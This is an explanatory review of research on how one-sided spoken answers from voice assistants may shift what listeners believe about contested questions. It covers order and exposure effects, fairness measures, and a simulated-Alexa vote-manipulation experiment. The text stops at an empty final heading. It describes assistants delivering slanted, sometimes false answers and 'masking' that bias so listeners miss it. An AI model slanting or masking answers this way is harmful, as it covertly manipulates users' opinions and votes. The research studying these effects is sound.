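# One-sided answers in voice search and their effect on what people believe about contested questions

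## How voice search answers contested questions, and where bias can enter

Voice search means asking a question aloud to a device, such as a phone, a smart speaker or a car, and hearing the answer. The market research firm EMARKETER (2026) lists the main products as Amazon's Alexa and Alexa+, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant, Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice. One short answer is enough for a question about the weather or a train time, but it may have room for only one side of a contested question, on which informed people disagree. Researchers who study search engines have begun to ask whether such answers change what listeners believe, though most of what they know about biased search comes from research on results shown on screens.

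*Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Should zoos exist?" as an example. Someone who types it into a search engine gets a list of links and snippets. A glance may be enough to see that one link leads to a zoo association and another to an animal rights group. The reader can skip the first, open two pages side by side, and return to the list later.

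Someone who asks a voice assistant about zoos while cooking might hear only that zoos breed endangered species and teach children about animals. The listener cannot skim ahead for an objection or compare opposing arguments side by side, and must ask again to hear the answer a second time. The source stays unknown unless the system names it. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) point out that text interfaces often put important passages in bold or attach sources to an answer. These cues have no ready counterpart in speech. The listener could ask for the case against zoos, but would first have to suspect that the answer left something out.

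### Terms

Research on the problem has a small vocabulary, which the zoo question can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversational search | Looking for information by talking with a system that answers aloud, with no screen | A cook asks a smart speaker whether zoos should exist, then asks about the animals' health. |
| Stance | The side a passage or answer takes on a contested question, for (PRO) or against (CON) | "Zoos save species from extinction" is PRO, and "captivity harms elephants" is CON. |
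| Biased exposure | Hearing or seeing one stance more, earlier or in a better light than the other | The speaker reads out three arguments for zoos and one against. |
| Exposure effect | A change of attitude that comes from the proportion of each stance a person meets | A neutral listener favours zoos after three PRO passages and one CON, but stays neutral after two of each. |
| Order effect | A change of attitude that comes from which stance is first or last when the proportions are equal | Two people hear the same four passages, and the one who heard the PRO passages first ends up friendlier to zoos. |
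| Confirmation bias | The tendency to seek, accept and remember what agrees with one's existing view | A zoo member remembers the breeding programmes and forgets the elephants. |

Researchers measure attitude by asking people to rate their position on a question before and after the search, for example on a seven-point scale. The attitude change is the difference between the two ratings.

An answer can be biased both in how many arguments it gives each side and in the order it presents them. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to give both sides the same number of arguments, with one group getting PRO, PRO, CON, CON and another getting CON, CON, PRO, PRO. A spoken answer that contains a single argument has no order, and it is the most extreme form of biased exposure.

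### From the question to the voice

Bias can enter before the system retrieves anything. People tend to address an assistant in natural sentences, which leave more room for presuppositions than keywords do. Ji and colleagues contrast "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" with a question about what the efficiencies of renewable energy are. The first question assumes that renewable energy is inefficient, and a system that looks for the closest match will tend to find pages that explain why. Tone can also convey a view. The same researchers imagine a sceptic asking whether climate change is *really* happening. A typed query stays visible above the results, where the user may notice the slant and retype it, but a spoken query leaves no text to reread.

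Conversation itself may encourage leading questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), an experiment on search systems that run on large language models, participants asked more confirmatory questions (ones that seek support for a view they already hold) when using conversational systems than when using ordinary web search. The experiment studied conversational search in general, not voice. Participants' attitudes to the topic also barely moved, with mean changes between −0.08 and 0.08 in every condition. The researchers suggested that this was because the systems, which they had left neutral, still gave fairly balanced information despite the confirmatory questions.

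Bias can also enter during retrieval, because the available documents may be incomplete or wrong and the ranking algorithm may favour one stance. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cite an example from Gao and Shah (2020), in which a Google search for "coffee health" returned a results page that did not balance the benefits of coffee against the harms. A user can at least inspect such a page, but the newest voice products run the search without the user hearing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model, in ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, that manages the conversation and delegates any question needing a web search to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. GPT-Live can keep talking during the search and then report the result, so a slant in the spoken answer may originate in a model that the user never talks to directly.

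Voice search is probably most constrained when choosing what to read out. Ten links fit on a page, but few people would listen to ten documents. In planning an experiment with spoken passages, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cut the usual ten results to four and each web page to a summary of fewer than thirty words, which leaves less than 120 words, or under a minute of speech, for a whole controversy. On screens, one remedy for bias is to show people more perspectives, but in speech each added perspective lengthens the answer and gives the listener more to hold in mind. Ji and colleagues expect that someone who loses patience with a long answer will ask for a shorter one, which may introduce bias.

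Counting stances also does not show whether the selection was fair. Ji and colleagues use the example of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Arguments about it can concern tax, capitalism, healthcare or poverty, and they want experimenters to control these subtopics as carefully as the stance. An answer with one PRO and one CON argument, both about tax, has equal numbers on each side but leaves out poverty.

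Bias can also enter through the order in which information is presented. Users of a results page interact more with the items at the top. There is a little direct evidence for voice. Trippas and colleagues found in 2015 that when a question had several facets, listeners paid more attention to the first and last responses than to the ones between. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew whether order also changes listeners' attitudes. Ji and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that a sighted listener takes in only the first few sentences and draws a conclusion from those. A two-sided answer that opens with the case for zoos would then affect that listener much as a one-sided answer would.

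The last influence is delivery. A system can state an argument flatly or with a hedge, and in a confident or a doubtful voice. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which the confidence of a speaker's voice affected how believable listeners found the statement, and listeners began to form a judgement at the start of the utterance. They also cite Goodman and Mayhorn, who found that people trusted automated agents with female voices more than those with male voices, but were less willing to act on an agent's information as its pitch rose. Female voices are on average higher, so these two results are hard to reconcile, and designers can't draw a simple rule from them for making a voice neutral. Ji and colleagues considered it an open problem how a system's voice affects beliefs on contested questions or strengthens confirmation bias.

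Unlike older assistants, GPT-Live can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. OpenAI presents these sounds as signs of attention, but a user asking a slanted question might well hear them as agreement.

### Why listening may matter

Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues call the voice channel "transient and linear" because each word disappears as the next one comes, and the words arrive in a single sequence at a pace the speaker sets. A listener can't return to an argument as a reader can, so they have to keep it in working memory, the small store in which people briefly hold information they are using, while following the next sentence.

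According to Ji and colleagues, speech first enters working memory, which acts as a buffer. The listener then processes it for meaning, and some of it may pass into long-term memory. Information that seems irrelevant or conflicts with the listener's existing view of the subject is either lost or takes more effort to interpret. If that is right, confirmation bias can operate during listening, before the listener deliberately weighs any arguments. A committed supporter of zoos might hear a balanced answer and remember only the half that favors zoos.

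Practice at listening also matters. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which sighted people understood less from listening than most people with a visual impairment did, spent more effort on audio-only material and recalled less of it. They infer that a listener who works hard just to follow an answer has less capacity for critical reasoning, which limits cognitive bias.

The early steps of this argument are based on research into hearing and memory. The final step, that weaker scrutiny leads to a larger change of attitude, is an inference. The opposite is also plausible, because a person who retains little of a one-sided answer may also retain little of its slant. We need experiments that present the same argument to some people as speech and to others as text to decide between the two.

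### Who relies on voice, and how many people use it

Both research teams name the same groups of people who rely on speech. Blind and partially sighted people and people with low literacy do so because reading is difficult or impossible for them, while sighted people do so when their eyes are busy, as in driving, cooking or exercising. A driver can look the question up later, but a blind user who has a screen reader speak the results page still gets linear audio. Ji and colleagues add that it would be unfair if spoken answers carried more bias than written ones, because the people with the fewest alternatives would be affected most, even though many of them are more practised listeners.

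The United States has good figures on smart speaker ownership. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026 Presentation* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,050 people aged 12 and over, in which 39% owned a smart speaker, or about 112 million people nationally. The share had stayed between 34% and 36% for the previous four years. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) puts ownership among adults at 35%, based on a February survey. The evidence on drivers is less direct. Among adults who had driven or ridden in a car in the previous month, 34% told Edison Research that they used Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, which connect a phone and its assistant to the car. Neither survey's ownership figure measures how often people ask these devices questions, let alone contested ones.

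Company figures come closer to measuring use. Siri handles 2.5 billion requests a day, Apple's Lilian Rincon said at a company event on 9 September (Schwartz, 2026, *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily*). Apple cited the number again in its November earnings discussion, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). A request can be a command to set a kitchen timer or a question about zoos. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Dictation turns speech into text, so some of them speak their question but read the reply.

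ChatGPT Voice does not always fit the strict definition of spoken conversational search either. It can show visual cards for topics such as weather, stocks and sports while the user talks, so the exchange may not be purely audio unless the phone is out of sight, such as in a pocket.

Many people already accept a composed answer instead of a list of links, at least in writing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The survey did not separate spoken from typed use.

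The companies expect people to talk to AI more. In June, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. In July, Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees GPT-Live as a step towards voice becoming the main way people use AI.

### The claim about society

Ji and colleagues make the broadest claim about the possible effects of one-sided answers. They write that a biased system for spoken argument search can "lead to polarized societies, reinforce stereotypes" and influence public opinion on critical matters.

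Polarisation and the reinforcement of stereotypes are separate harms, and they need different evidence. Polarisation means that people or groups move further apart. If one assistant gave every user the same case for zoos and every user moved towards it, public opinion would shift without becoming more polarised. For polarisation, users would have to hear different answers, perhaps because they asked different leading questions, or react to the same answer in opposite ways. Reinforcing a stereotype concerns what answers imply about a group of people, and may involve no open controversy.

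Ji and colleagues support the claim with other literature and did not test it themselves. The works they cite for effects on society include a 2021 experiment by Draws and colleagues, in which people used a results page on a screen. They also mention evidence that listening to podcasts, which are audio but not search, affects political leaning. In their own laboratory study, seven people listened to search results of about a minute each on twelve topics while sensors recorded brain activity and skin conductance. The participants rated how difficult the material was to understand. The experiment did not manipulate bias, and the researchers offered the recordings as a demonstration of method.

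Their table of earlier research, organised by what each study measured, listed voice studies of trust, engagement and listening effort, but none of cognitive bias. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, reported a similar gap that year. They knew of research on only one kind of bias in voice settings, a technical one in how accurately systems recognise phrases spoken by different groups.

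## Does the order of spoken arguments matter, or their proportion?

A voice assistant that reads out four arguments about zoos can favour one side by giving it three of the four, or by giving each side two but reading one side's pair first. It matters which bias changes minds, because a designer would fix the first by finding another argument and the second by reordering the four already chosen. No published experiment appears to have settled the question for speech. The best evidence comes from search results pages, where order and proportion are hard to separate because readers rarely look at everything.

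### Biased rankings on a screen

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described the search engine manipulation effect in 2015, in which people change their attitude after viewing a ranked list of results that favours one side. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, summarising this work, report that biased rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20%. Other researchers found similar effects with medical treatments and vaccination.

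Suppose eight of the ten results on the first page support zoos, and most of those eight are near the top. If a reader comes away friendlier to zoos, the reason may be the number of supporting results or their position. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, noticed that the earlier studies, including Epstein and Robertson's, had all used lists with a majority for one side on the first page. Either cause, or both, could explain what those studies found.

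Draws and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that fixed the proportion and varied only the order. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. To choose topics, they surveyed 100 people on 18 controversies and kept five on which opinion leaned neither way and most people had mild views. These were whether social networking sites are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether mobile phone radiation is safe, whether to ban bottled water, and whether obesity is a disease.

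For each of five topics, they collected real results from Bing, paid crowd workers to rate the stance of each one, and built a list with five results for and five against. They then arranged each list in three ways, for a 5 × 3 design. The low-bias ranking mixed the two sides down the page, the extreme ranking put all five results for one side above all five for the other, and the moderate ranking fell in between. Half the lists favoured PRO and half favoured CON.

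The analysis covered 364 people, each with a mild view on their assigned topic. They had to spend at least two minutes with the list and could open any results they liked. They rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before and after.

Seventy per cent of participants changed their views by at least one point, and the average change in either direction was 1.06 points. But people who saw the extreme ranking changed their views about as much as people who saw the mixed one (F = 1.67, p = 0.19). A sample that is too small can also produce such a result, so Draws and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 8.56 times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did. Participants also failed to notice the manipulation, rating a list with one side stacked on top as no less diverse than a mixed one.

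This is moderate evidence against an order effect, but the main test used only the size of each person's change and ignored its direction, so someone who moved away from the favoured side counted the same as someone who moved towards it. Draws and colleagues did this because half the lists favoured each side, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They could instead have counted movement towards the favoured side as positive, which would have tested the prediction more directly.

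Their exploratory analyses, which they had not preregistered, did look at direction:

| Ranking bias | PRO share of opened results, list favouring PRO | PRO share of opened results, list favouring CON | Mean attitude change, list favouring PRO | Mean attitude change, list favouring CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.53 | 0.49 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate | 0.66 | 0.44 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 0.74 | 0.32 | +0.50 | −0.17 |

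With the extreme ranking, people who saw PRO on top ended up 0.67 points apart from people who saw CON on top (p = 0.01). Which results people opened may explain the gap. About 55% of participants opened the first result, but only about 15% opened the sixth or any below it. Someone who stopped halfway down an extreme list had read only one side, although the whole list was balanced.

Two more analyses support this. Among the 344 people who opened at least one result, those who opened a larger share of PRO results moved further towards PRO (r = 0.34, or about 12% of the variation in attitude change). Among the 77 people who happened to open equal numbers from each side, the side favoured by the ranking made no detectable difference (p = 0.85). So the order of the list seems to have affected attitudes mainly through an exposure effect, by changing how much of what people read came from each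 side.

The p-value of 0.01 would have missed the 0.006 threshold the team set for its main tests, and 77 people are too few to rule out a small order effect. Participants also chose what to open, so someone already warming to zoos might have opened more results in favour of them. Draws and colleagues checked part of this and found that participants' initial attitudes did not predict which side they opened.

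An earlier experiment with on-screen search results also fits the exposure account. When researchers warned people that a ranking was biased, people examined more of the results and so read a more balanced set, and the manipulation effect weakened.

### Why the screen studies can disagree

The 2015 and 2021 findings are compatible if proportion accounts for most of the effect. Epstein and Robertson's participants saw a first page with more results for one side, so almost any way of reading it gave them more of that side. Draws and colleagues' participants saw a balanced page, and many read far enough to see both sides. Their clicks fell off less steeply than in earlier research, where only about 3% of people clicked the tenth result. A two-minute minimum may have encouraged them to keep reading. In ordinary use, the same balanced page could have a stronger effect because people may look only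 briefly at the top two or three links.

The studies also covered different subjects. Epstein and Robertson studied votes, while Draws and colleagues deliberately left out highly politicised topics. They could assign participants only to topics on which those participants had mild views, so 209 of the 364 were given the topic of obesity and just nine were given zoos. Their finding on order therefore rests largely on the question of whether obesity is a disease. They also planned the sample to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one.

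Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, varied both the order and the proportion of on-screen results over three consecutive searches. Some pages put results that agreed with the participant at the top, and others filled all of the top six places with them. Among 1,321 participants, most of the attitude change happened in the first search. The biased page's place in the sequence also mattered, but only for people who rated themselves less open to conflicting opinions. The average self-rating was 5.9 out of seven, so these people were less open only in comparison with the other participants.

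If the first search also accounts for most of the change in belief when answers are spoken, a follow-up question may come too late to undo the effect of a slanted first answer. But Wang and Liu required participants to open at least three results in each search, and a single spoken reply may contain less information than three results.

### What changes when people listen

The order of search results on a page can change the proportion of arguments people read from each side, because they leave some results unread. Someone who listens to all four passages of a spoken answer hears both sides in the proportion the system set. If order still changed that listener's attitude, the cause would have to be how people remember or weigh what they hear.

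However, many listeners won't wait for the end. A cook who says "stop" after the second passage of PPCC (two PRO passages followed by two CON) has heard only PRO arguments, while the same interruption in PCPC leaves the cook with one argument from each side. For people who interrupt, the order of the arguments can therefore change the proportion they hear, just as it does for what people read on a page.

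The same could happen over several turns. Ji and colleagues suggest that users may accept an answer they agree with and ask nothing more, but may rephrase the question after an unwelcome answer until the answers suit them better. A supporter of zoos who hears the PRO case first would then have little reason to continue, while an opponent would have a reason to ask again.

An experiment has to separate the effect of order from the effect of listeners stopping early, and it has to vary the order of arguments within the answer. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) studied a different kind of sequence, in which people used a search page and an AI-generated podcast one after the other.

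### An experiment designed for voice

In 2024, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne described a planned experiment on the order and proportion of arguments in spoken answers. They had published no results from it by early December 2026. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S PhD Student wins third place at ACM ICMI’24*, reported that the lead author was still a doctoral student in December 2024, working on fair question answering for intelligent assistants.

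The design adapts the study by Draws and colleagues to audio. It uses the same five topics and labelled web pages, but drops pages with neutral or extreme positions. The team asked ChatGPT for each page's justification for supporting or attacking the claim, then for a summary of that justification in fewer than thirty words. This keeps the passages similar in length but may make them more one-sided than their sources. If a page opposes zoos but concedes that they have some benefits, its summary could easily omit the concession.

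Amazon Polly, a text-to-speech program, reads all the passages in a voice of the same gender, without changes of pitch or added pauses. This prevents a warmer or more confident voice from giving one side an advantage.

The plan was to recruit 400 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person would go through these steps:

1. State an attitude on a seven-point scale, and receive a topic on which that attitude is neutral or mild.
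2. Read a short background story that gives a reason to search, then ask a question aloud in their own words. The wording has no effect on the answer.
3. Listen to four passages, in one of four sequences.
4. Rate the topic again on the same scale.
5. Answer questions about their willingness to consider opposing views and about how diverse the passages seemed.
6. Read a transcript of the four passages in a jumbled order and put them back in the order they heard.

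With two possible stances in each of four positions, there are 16 possible sequences. Six are balanced, with two passages on each side. Eight have three passages on one side and one on the other, and the remaining two, PPPP and CCCC, are wholly one-sided. The team used four of these sequences, choosing a fair one and an unfair one from both the balanced group and the unbalanced group.

An order effect would appear as a difference between the two balanced sequences. An exposure effect would appear as a difference between balanced and unbalanced sequences, but this test is less clean because the order changes along with the proportion. With 400 people, each condition would have about 100, but each combination of condition and topic would have only 20, even if people were spread evenly across topics. Draws and colleagues' experience with the topics of obesity and zoos suggests that they would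 not be.

The design has no group that reads the same passages, so it could show that order matters in speech but not that it matters more in speech than in writing. It also leaves out the shortest kind of spoken answer, which gives a single argument. A separate experiment with a simulated Alexa comes closer to testing that.

### Scoring the fairness of a sequence

The RMIT team used three measures from research on discrimination to decide which sequences were fair. Yang and Stoyanovich developed them in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016) for rankings of people, such as job applicants or borrowers. Under these measures, a ranking is fair when a protected group, such as women, makes up about the same share near the top as in the whole population. Imbalances near the top count more because a high position is worth more than a low one.

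*Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues, 2021) applied the measures to arguments by treating one stance as the protected group. Yang and Stoyanovich had checked the balance after every ten places, but the 2021 version checks it after every place, which suits a list of only four or five items.

The simplest of the three is the normalised discounted difference, or rND. For four passages, where a fair share is one half, the calculation before normalisation is:

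**rND = the sum, for i = 1 to 4, of |PRO share of the first i passages − 1/2| ÷ log₂(i + 1)**

Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives the four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. In the sequence PPCC, the PRO share is 1 after the first and second passages, 2/3 after the third and 1/2 after the fourth. Its distances from the fair share of 1/2 are therefore 0.50, 0.50, 0.17 and 0. The score is the weighted sum of these distances, (0.50 × 1) + (0.50 × 0.63) + (0.17 × 0.50) + (0 × 0.43), or about 0.90. A higher score means a less fair sequence.

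| Sequence | PRO share after 1, 2, 3 and 4 passages | rND before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| PCPC | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.58 |
| PCCP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.58 |
| PCPP | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.69 |
| PPCC | 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.90 |
| PPPC | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 | 1.17 |
| PPPP | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.28 |

These numbers are illustrative, not the RMIT team's scores. The team combined the three measures into a single score, where higher means fairer.

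No sequence can reach zero in this calculation, because the first passage has to take one side, which adds a penalty of 0.50. A real spoken answer has the same problem unless it opens with a sentence that mentions both positions.

The second measure, rKL, replaces the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It penalises a wholly one-sided start more heavily relative to a slight imbalance, but it ranks the six sequences in the table in the same order as the first measure does.

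The third measure, rRD, compares the ratio of PRO to CON passages with the ratio in the whole pool of arguments. It gives odd results for short lists. Without any CON passages, the ratio would require division by zero, so it is set to zero. Under the same weights, PPPC then scores 2.99 and PPPP only 2.56, so the sequence with no opposing argument looks fairer than the one with an opposing argument. Yang and Stoyanovich had warned that rRD is not meaningful when the ranking favours the protected group. Averaging it with the other two measures would reduce the problem.

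The choice of measure also affects how real systems rank. In 2021 Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues scored 21 systems from an argument-retrieval competition across 49 topics. The systems' rankings by rND and by rRD were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The systems that found the most relevant arguments were not necessarily the fairest by any of the measures.

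A larger difficulty is that these scores are based on the assumption that order matters, which is what the RMIT experiment tests. They give the most weight to the first positions, so PPCC, with two arguments on each side, comes out less fair than PCPP, with three against one. If listeners respond mainly to proportion, PPCC should change their attitudes less than PCPP, and the scores rank the two the wrong way round. Draws and colleagues similarly argued from their own results that if order has no effect of its own, a list does not need to be balanced at every position, and a measure should penalise imbalance only where it could change what people believe.

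### The first and last things people hear

The weights in these formulas come from research on screens, where attention falls steadily from the top of the page. Attention may follow a different pattern when people listen. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues report that *Results Presentation Methods for a Spoken Conversational Search System* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2015) found that listeners paid more attention to the first and last spoken responses than to those in the middle.

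If listeners also notice the first and last arguments most when the question is contested, two sequences with the same rND score can differ in bias. PCPC and PCCP both score 0.58, but PCPC opens with PRO and closes with CON, while PCCP opens and closes with PRO. PCCP could therefore favor a zoo association even though it gives each side two arguments.

The choice of which sequences to compare also affects what an experiment can detect. By all three measures, the least fair balanced sequences are PPCC and its mirror image, CCPP. Each puts one side first and the other last. If the first and last positions influence attitudes about equally, their effects could cancel out, and researchers might wrongly conclude that order makes no difference. Comparing PCCP with CPPC would be a more sensitive test, because each sequence gives one side both the first and last positions.

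Theory does not clearly predict whether the first or the last arguments should have more influence. Draws and colleagues noted that people can give extra weight to whatever they meet last, but they expected the first items to count for more when people take in only a few, as in web search. A spoken answer of four short passages is brief, which would favor the first passage, but the last passage is freshest in memory when the listener rates the topic.

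If listeners in the RMIT design's reordering task place the first and last passages correctly but confuse the two in the middle, that would support the pattern Trippas and colleagues found. It would not show how much of each argument listeners had retained, because the transcript supplies the content again. Asking them to say what they remember before showing them any text would measure retention directly.

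### Finding out what a listener took in

Draws and colleagues could suggest an exposure effect because they had a record of which search results each person opened. A voice system can record that it played an argument, but not whether the listener followed it or was paying attention to something else, such as cooking.

Ji and colleagues propose to fill this gap with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. They hope it can do for listening what eye-tracking does for reading. If unwelcome information does drop out before it reaches memory, a halt in activity in the brain regions that process language might indicate that a person heard an opposing argument and discarded it. They cite an experiment on team decisions by Minas and colleagues whose findings supported this account.

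Their seven-person pilot could not test this idea because they did not manipulate bias, so there was no favoured side to compare with brain activity. The sample was also too small to estimate how listeners in general respond.

Such signals may be harder to interpret than to record. Skin conductance, for example, rises when a person is aroused. Two of the studies that Ji and colleagues cite found that it rose when people met information that contradicted their views, but Minas and colleagues found that it rose in response to information that supported their views. A rise during the case against zoos could therefore mean that the listener objected or agreed, and researchers would need attitude ratings from before and after to tell which.

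## One biased answer from a simulated Alexa

The shortest spoken answer to a contested question gives a single argument. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how far such an answer can move undecided people. They use "answer bot" for any device that gives a single simple answer, such as a smart speaker, phone assistant or talking toy. The answer bot effect is the extent to which those answers change people's opinions and behaviour. Robert Epstein, the lead author, also described the search engine manipulation effect.

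Two of the paper's three experiments used search pages on a screen, and the third used a simulated Alexa. The Alexa experiment is evidence about voice search because participants heard the answers, with the reservation that they clicked on their questions instead of asking them aloud.

### How the experiment worked

Epstein and colleagues recruited 1,138 eligible US voters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 87% had used an assistant such as Alexa or Siri. The team wanted people with no existing preference, so it chose the 2019 contest for prime minister of Australia between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants rated their familiarity with Morrison at 1.14 on average and with Shorten at 1.05, on a ten-point scale where 1 meant "not at all" familiar.

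Each participant went through these steps:

1. Read a neutral biography of each candidate, about 120 words long, covering birth, education, career and family but no policies.
2. Rate each candidate for overall impression, likeability and trust. Mark a preference between them on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5, then choose one to vote for, with no option to abstain.
3. Click on one, four or six questions from a list of ten.
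4. Listen as "Dyslexa", the imitation Alexa, answers each question aloud.
5. Answer the rating and voting questions again, and report whether anything about the questions or answers was bothersome.

The ten questions covered terrorism, mental health, homelessness, student loans, online dangers to children, speed limits, care of the elderly, college admission tests, relations with the United States and new airports. The team left out hot-button issues such as abortion, because the same answer could have attracted some participants to a candidate and repelled others.

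The answers in the pro-Morrison and pro-Shorten conditions were almost identical, but with the two men's names swapped. For example, people in the pro-Morrison condition who asked about relations with the United States heard that Morrison wanted to strengthen them, while Shorten wanted to keep increasing trade with Russia and China. Five independent raters judged the two sets of answers about equally slanted, at −3.3 and +3.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

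Because the names were swapped, the results can't be explained by one candidate having better policies, but some answers also had to be false. According to the reply about homelessness, only the favoured candidate had published a proposal, which cannot be true of both men. A one-sided answer about zoos could be entirely true, so this experiment tested a cruder kind of bias than most people would meet on such a question.

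Epstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups, which differed in how many questions they asked and whether one answer favoured the opposing candidate. Two groups got such an answer to their second question. The researchers call this a mask, because it makes the bias in the other answers harder to notice.

Within each group, some people heard answers favouring Morrison, some heard answers favouring Shorten, and the rest were controls, whose first answer favoured either man at random and whose later answers alternated. Controls in the one-answer group therefore heard a slanted answer too, but about half of those answers favoured each man, so the effects should have cancelled out.

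### Vote manipulation power

The main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in people choosing the favoured candidate after biased content:

**VMP = (p′ − p) ÷ p × 100**

Here p is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before hearing the answers, and p′ is the number who chose him afterwards. Suppose 100 undecided voters are split 50 to 50 beforehand. A VMP of 43.8%, the result for a single answer, would add about 22 votes (43.8% of 50) to the favoured candidate's total, making the vote 72 to 28.

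The percentage is therefore about twice the share of voters who move, and is easy to misread. In *Watching the watchers*, an article about the 2015 search study, Zweig quotes Epstein as saying that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. If that figure is the same kind of relative increase, it means that 40 in every 100 voters shift when the starting split is even.

VMP also depends on how many supporters a candidate has at the start. If 22 people join a candidate who had 50 supporters, the VMP is 44%, but if he had 40, it is 55%. In very small groups it can exceed 100%. Among the 19 people in the one-answer group who had never used a voice assistant, it was 116.7%, which corresponds to a rise from six supporters to thirteen.

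The table shows the results for people who heard biased answers, with the change among controls for comparison. Preference is the average position on the 11-point scale, where positive numbers favour the candidate the answers supported. The effect size, d, is the change in preference divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Answers heard | People | VMP | Change among controls | Preference before | Preference after | d | Reported bias |
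|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 43.8% | 0.0% | 0.61 | 1.70 | 0.42 | 4.9% |
| Four, all for one candidate | 153 | 59.5% | 6.6% | −0.01 | 2.41 | 0.93 | 23.5% |
| Four, the second for the opponent | 156 | 59.2% | 2.7% | −0.10 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Six, all for one candidate | 145 | 65.8% | 7.1% | 0.21 | 2.67 | 1.04 | 40.7% |
| Six, the second for the opponent | 154 | 50.0% | 6.8% | 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.79 | 7.1% |

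In the one-answer group, 73 of the 142 people (51%) chose the favoured candidate before hearing the answer, which was a few sentences long, and 105 (74%) did afterwards. These are the only head counts that fit the group's published percentages.

More answers had a larger effect, but the first accounted for most of the effect on votes. Increasing the number of answers from one to six raised VMP by half. On the 11-point scale, however, four answers moved people more than twice as far as one (2.42 points against 1.09). Later answers seem to have made many people surer of a choice they had already made.

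The effect of a mask, meaning one opposing answer, also depends on the measure. With four answers, the mask left VMP almost unchanged but reduced the average shift in preference from 2.42 points to 1.48. VMP doesn't capture that difference because it is based on a forced choice, which counts a listener who barely prefers Morrison the same as one who is certain. With six answers, the mask cut VMP by about 16 percentage points but had a smaller effect on the preference scale.

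These groups provide some of the missing evidence on how the proportion of spoken answers for each side affects listeners. The masked sequence of four had the PCPP pattern, with three answers for one side and the opposing answer in second place. Controls heard two answers for each candidate. Many votes shifted among listeners who heard the three-to-one mix and few shifted among controls, which is an exposure effect. Half the controls heard about Morrison first and half about Shorten, so comparing the two halves could have shown an order effect, but Epstein and colleagues did not report that comparison.

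Opinions of the candidates changed too. After one answer, the average impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.50 on the ten-point scale, while that of his opponent fell by 0.97. Only three of the ten scripted answers included a separate statement about the opponent, and two of those statements were only that he had said little or nothing on the subject. Listeners may have held silence about a candidate against him, in which case an answer could harm one side just by leaving it out.

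### Noticing the bias

The researchers asked participants whether anything had bothered them and looked for complaints about slanted content. They did not ask directly about bias because a leading question might have prompted people to report it. This method misses anyone who noticed the bias but did not mind it or did not type an explanation.

After a single answer, 4.9% of listeners reported bias, which is unsurprising because they had nothing to compare it with. When listeners heard six answers that all supported the same candidate, 40.7% reported bias, but only 7.1% did when one of the six supported his opponent.

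It is less clear whether noticing the bias protected anyone. In the unmasked four-answer group, VMP was 21.7% among the 36 people who reported bias and 75.0% among the 117 who did not. Epstein and colleagues concluded that people trust a voice assistant less when they notice bias. They contrasted this with biased search results, where people who notice the bias tend to move even further towards the favoured side.

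But the people who noticed the bias were more likely to prefer the favoured candidate to begin with. Among the 36 who noticed, the share choosing him rose from 64% to 78% (23 to 28 people, calculated from the percentages). Among those who did not notice, it rose from 48% to 84% (56 to 98 people, calculated the same way). People who noticed did move less, but a smaller share of them could still switch to him, and most of them ended up choosing him anyway.

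In the unmasked six-answer group, VMP did not differ detectably between the 59 people who reported bias (63.3%) and the other 86 (67.4%; p = 0.61). Each of the remaining groups had only 7 to 11 people who noticed bias, too few to be informative. Participants also chose whether to report bias, so even a clear difference could reflect the kind of person who reports it rather than an effect of noticing.

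### How much of the shift is manipulation?

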